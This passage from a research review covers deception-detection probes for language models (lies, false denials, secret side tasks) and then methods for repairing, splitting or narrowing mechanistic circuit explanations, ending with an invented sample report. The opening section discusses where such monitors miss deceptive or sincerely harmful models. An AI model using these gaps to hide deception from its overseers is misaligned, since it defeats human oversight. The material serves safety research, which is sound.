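| Denials of knowledge | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Both combined | 47% | 7% | 38% |

The combination catches fewer lies than the first detector alone when both flag the same share of honest responses. At the shared threshold it appears to catch more, but it also flags more than twice as many honest responses. The combination did help with the lies it was meant for, raising the AUC from 0.72 to 0.79 where lies and honest denials used exactly the same words.

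Moustafa and colleagues suggest sending each input to whichever specialised probe suits it best. This limits false alarms, because only one probe checks each response. But it requires a reliable way to recognise the type of situation, and deception or harm could go undetected if an input is sent to the wrong probe.

The alternative is to train one probe on more kinds of deception, but the evidence is mixed. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.732 on the others, while training on every dataset except the one being tested raised this to 0.850. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and a mixture of all three was not the best training set for any of their tests. However, they used only 1,000 of these examples and a linear probe, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger mixtures.

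The FIBS results suggest that the number of training examples matters more than the number of sources. Performance on the secret side tasks was still improving at about 153,000 examples. With the number of examples fixed at 15,000 or 39,000, adding more sources changed the average AUC by at most 0.015. This comparison covered only secret side tasks, so it doesn't show whether variety helps with false denials or other kinds of lie.

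Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes for deceptive intent miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful conduct is right.

A broad probe is probably the better starting point, because nobody can list every kind of deception in advance and the FIBS probes worked well in settings far from their training data. A targeted probe is worth adding when the broad one has low recall on an important kind of deception. The fair comparison is between the broad probe alone and both probes together at the same total false-positive rate, with recall reported for each kind of lie and false positives for each kind of honest response.

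## Repairing, splitting or narrowing the explanation, and reporting the result

If a faithfulness gap remains after checks for chance and measurement error, a researcher can repair the explanation to cover the subgroup it fails on, use a separate explanation for that subgroup, or stop claiming to explain it. A repaired explanation is usually larger, separate explanations need a rule for choosing which one applies to each input, and a narrower claim leaves some inputs unexplained.

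### Repairing the IOI circuit

Circuits for IOI reproduce nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct answers but few of its errors, and Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to recover those errors. The simplest was to reweight the prompts in ACDC's search, which normally count equally. Giving the errors half of the total weight raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

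These repairs lose far more matches with the model than they gain because errors are so rare. On 10,000 ordinary prompts, reweighting would recover about 24 of the model's 88 errors but lose about 760 of its correct choices, lowering overall agreement with the model from 97.9% to 90.5%.

Adding components to the manual circuit worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each of them an attention head at a particular token position. They compared each candidate circuit C with the original circuit C₀ using the score

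J(C) = A_err(C) − 8 × max(0, A_ok(C₀) − A_ok(C) − 0.005) − λ × (head outputs added per prompt)

The first term rewards reproducing the model's errors. The second has no effect until agreement on correct answers has dropped by half a percentage point, after which each further point lost offsets eight points of agreement on errors. The third keeps the circuit small.

The search added 63 nodes to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where the model made errors, and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% where the model was correct. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's 225 errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement rose by only 0.12 percentage points, so the repair would hardly have shown in an aggregate score.

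A larger circuit may reproduce more errors just because it keeps more of the model. The researchers checked this by adding random sets of nodes with the same structure, which raised error agreement to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. About a quarter of the improvement could therefore come from size alone. A circuit can also reproduce more errors by favouring the repeated name on every prompt, since that name is always the model's wrong answer. The researchers tested this with a constant bias towards the repeated name, set to lose as many correct choices as the extension did, and error agreement was only 20%.

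The repair also worked under resample ablation, where agreement improved on both errors and correct answers. But on a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 points, twice the first estimate and above the half-point limit the researchers had set.

### How the object changes the answer

A larger circuit that reproduces more of the model's errors is a better copy of the model, but it explains those errors only if researchers can work out what the added nodes do. For example, given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small chooses Courtney instead of the correct answer, Sara. In the original circuit, one group of heads suppresses the repeated name, so later heads copy the other name to the output. The added nodes supply information about the object, here the bone. This changes the suppression signal, and the later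 heads copy the repeated name instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account on the 137 newly reproduced errors:

- Inserting only the changed suppression signal into the original circuit produced the model's wrong name on 120 of them.
- Replacing the object information with that of the word "snack" restored the right name on 107.
- When they made the same replacement but held the suppression signal fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

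The object therefore acts largely through the suppression signal. It also acts through five heads in the first layer, which affect how later heads retrieve the correct name. Restoring this effect reproduced 35 of the errors.

This fits the earlier adversarial search, in which the IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts where the object was a kiss or a necklace. The published three-step algorithm ignores the object, so one repair might be to add that GPT-2 small discards the repeated name unless the object interferes. But nobody has identified which property of the object matters, so the repaired version can't yet predict which new prompts the model will get wrong.

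Some repairs raise the score without improving the explanation. For a Qwen2.5 circuit that answers science questions, Zhang and colleagues fitted a constant bias for each answer option. This raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. The biases only correct the circuit's output and give no evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

### Optimising for the worst group

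Reweighting requires someone to choose the weights. Researchers who train classifiers have a method that adjusts them automatically, called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a classifier θ to solve

minimise over θ: the largest average loss L_g(θ) of any group g

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeatedly shifts weight towards groups with a high loss while it trains the classifier. The groups in their tests combined the correct label with a misleading cue, such as waterbirds photographed against land. These are the accuracies on new data, with the average first and the worst group second:

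| Task | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| How two sentences relate | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowers average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. On the sentence task, equal weights did worse than ordinary training even on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for some problems, no fixed set of weights gives the best result for the worst group. Their proof requires a non-convex loss, and choosing which connections to keep in a circuit is also a non-convex problem. It is therefore doubtful that giving errors half the weight, or any other fixed share, leads to the best IOI circuit.

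The gains also depended on preventing the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Otherwise, its training loss is close to zero in every group, and group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. On the hair colour task, worst-group accuracy on new data was 41.1% with standard settings and 86.7% with a strong penalty on large weights.

The same objective can be written for a circuit. Let F_g(C) be the faithfulness of circuit C on group g, computed as a ratio of means, and let U_g(C) = |1 − F_g(C)|. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness in this way, which counts an overshoot as a failure too. The search would then be

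minimise over C: the largest value of U_g(C) + a/√n_g for any group g, where C has at most k connections

Here n_g is the number of prompts in group g and a is a constant. Sagawa and colleagues add the same term to their loss because small groups are easier to overfit. The limit k is needed because the full model, which has no unfaithfulness in any group, would otherwise be selected.

This objective is only a proposal, and it has a drawback. If the groups are the model's correct answers and its errors, and the score is agreement, it would rank a circuit that scores 45% on both above one that scores 99% and 44%. Limiting how far the score can fall elsewhere, like the half-point tolerance in the IOI search, would prevent this. Optimising a score also makes its flaws matter more, including the misrankings that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports.

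*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies a related method to sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning them with an objective that approximates the largest loss on any input instead of the average loss. The resulting latents cover more of the rare concepts but give less precise control over each one. The method works on individual inputs, so they don't need to be divided into groups.

For classifiers without group labels, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (*No Subclass Left Behind*, 2020) cluster each class by the network's internal features and then run group DRO on the clusters. On the hair-colour task, this raised accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 40.3% to 53.7%, still far below the 89.3% reached with the true groups. The cluster that best matched this group was only about 14% blond men. With features from another image network, the best match was about 93% blond men, and accuracy on the group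 rose to 87.3%. Repairs based on discovered groups can also lower accuracy. On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues found that one training method lost 8.5 points of average accuracy and 3.2 points on the worst group when it used the groups they had inferred.

Sohoni and colleagues also point out that some groups do badly because they are rare, while others are inherently hard. Giving a group extra weight helps only if the problem is rarity. In GPT-2 small, for example, a faithful circuit for closing three parentheses took over a thousand nodes, counting each head once for every token position it acts at. A ten-node circuit won't be faithful on those prompts, however heavily they are weighted.

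### A separate explanation for each group

If a model uses different computations for two groups of inputs, repairing one circuit until it covers both groups will merge those computations. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, let the explanation vary with the input instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10, and asked whether its seventh layer represents the three numbers separately or has already added two of them.

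To test whether the layer holds X + Y, they run the model on two sums, such as 4 + 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 + 7. They take the activations that supposedly hold X + Y in the second sum, insert them into the first, and check whether the answer becomes 12 + 8 = 20. Faithfulness is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. No informative hypothesis was fully faithful at this layer, so they divided the inputs between hypotheses:

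1. For each hypothesis, test swaps between all pairs of inputs.
2. Rank the inputs by how many swaps succeed, and add them to a group one at a time while the group's faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its hypothesis.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs.

Any input that fits no hypothesis goes to a trivial explanation, which holds only that the layer contains enough information to produce the answer. This is always faithful but reveals nothing about the intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second number next to faithfulness:

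strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial explanation) / (all inputs)

A second task, evaluating logical expressions, had 64 possible inputs. When perfect faithfulness was required, single hypotheses covered at most about half of them, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a faithfulness threshold of 80%, single hypotheses already covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

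There is still little evidence for this method. It selects the inputs on which each hypothesis works and then reports how well the hypothesis works on those same inputs, so some of the extra coverage could be luck. It also returns a list of inputs rather than a rule, so the result can't be applied to new inputs. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their idea with a rule in which the model uses one method when X is at most 3, another when X is between 4 and 6, and a third when X is larger. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the natural rule is to split the inputs by the order of the names.

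Researchers should test the explanations together with the rule that chooses between them, using new inputs. Suppose the rule picks the right circuit for 90% of prompts, and the right circuit scores 0.95 while the wrong one scores 0.30. The combined score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. Scoring each prompt with whichever circuit scores highest on it would give at least 0.95 and hide the rule's mistakes.

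In some cases, a model may use several mechanisms on the same input, so splitting the inputs into subgroups would not separate them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes three ways a model could recall what box D contains: using the box's position in the list, looking up the phrase that mentions box D, or following a pointer to the item itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes these mechanisms as interacting. If several of them contribute to the same answer, a rule that assigns each prompt to one mechanism is wrong, and the explanation has to specify how they combine.

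### Narrowing the claim

The easiest response is to state which inputs the explanation covers and exclude the rest. Early work on matching networks to algorithms looked for the largest set of inputs on which the match was perfect. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. A researcher can instead choose a tolerance and report the score within the stated scope.

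An explanation's scope is useful only if people can tell whether a new input falls within it. "English sentences with two names" meets this condition, but "prompts that the model answers correctly" usually does not. Restricting the IOI circuit to correctly answered prompts would also make the claim nearly empty, since an answer key would match the model's answers perfectly on those prompts.

Researchers also need to choose the explanation's scope before the final test. If they drop the five worst of 30 groups and average the rest, the score will rise even if the groups differ only by chance. The guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is a good example of a precise scope because it specifies the set of inputs, the replacement values outside the circuit and the tolerance.

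Another option is to keep the same inputs and claim less about them. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assign a meaning to a component just because the behaviour depends on it and a probe can read information from it. They also need an intervention that tests the proposed role. Without one, a researcher could still report how much ablating a head lowers the score, but not that the head "finds the repeated name".

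### When added complexity stops being an explanation

Repairing, splitting and narrowing can each be taken so far that the explanation is perfectly faithful but no longer explains anything. Repairs can continue until the circuit is the whole model, splitting until every input has its own circuit, and narrowing until the explanation covers only the tested inputs.

One can reasonably stop adding to an explanation when an addition improves the score on new inputs no more than a random addition of the same size, or when nobody can describe what it does well enough to predict a new case. The 63 nodes added to the IOI circuit clearly pass the first test but only partly pass the second. They also expand the circuit from 26 nodes to 89 to account for errors on less than 1% of prompts. The larger circuit is worthwhile for someone investigating those errors, but the original circuit with a stated exception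 is better for a short account of how GPT-2 small usually picks a name.

Splitting can also produce explanations that are hard to read. The circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for single IOI prompts had an average of 154 connections in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model describe the signal on each connection, then tested whether the description fitted inputs that activate the signal better than it fitted random inputs. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, but in Gemma only 31% did, so the Gemma circuits mostly show which parts are connected without explaining what the connections carry.

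### What to report

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines, such as testing on random or complete slices of the data and reporting the cases where an explanation fails. They warn against treating such guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

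Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the groups before comparing circuits, and reporting the number of prompts in each group, the ablation used and the results at several circuit sizes. Several sizes are needed because a gap between groups that closes at one size may reopen at another.

The following report is for an invented circuit in a small language model that decides whether a customer's message asks for a refund.

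| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 40 of the model's 144 attention heads determine its yes-or-no answer |
| Scope | Messages in English or Spanish that do not quote an earlier message; the causes of wrong answers are outside the claim |
| Score | Share of messages on which the circuit and the model give the same answer |
| Ablation | Mean over 1,000 other messages in the same language |
| Aggregate score | 94.8% on all messages, 95.8% within the scope |
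| Worst group | Wrongly answered messages, 53%; among groups that users can recognise in advance, messages with quotations, 61% |
| Source of the groups | Language from company records, correctness from an answer key, quotations from clustering 5,000 separate messages |
| Check on the discovered group | 400 new messages with quotations; the gap from English messages without them is 35 points under mean ablation and 29 under resample ablation |
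| Not searched | Other languages, messages over 500 words, messages written to mislead the model |

The scores for each group are:

| Group | Prevalence | Messages tested | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no quotation | 88% | 2,000 | 96% | 95–97% |
| Spanish, no quotation | 9% | 600 | 94% | 92–96% |
| Quotes an earlier message | 3% | 400 | 61% | 56–66% |
| Model answers correctly | 95% | 2,000 | 97% | 96–98% |
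| Model answers wrongly | 5% | 300 | 53% | 47–59% |

The first three groups cover all messages, and the last two divide the same messages in a different way. The aggregate weights each group by its prevalence, not by the number of messages tested, because the researchers collected extra messages with quotations. Excluding messages with quotations from the scope raises the aggregate by only one point, but it lets users know that the circuit often fails on this 3% of messages. On the model's wrong answers, the circuit does little better than a coin toss, so it can't be used to investigate them.

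The report should also give the limits of the search. The 5,000 clustered messages had less than a 95% chance of including even one example of a group rarer than about one message in 1,700.
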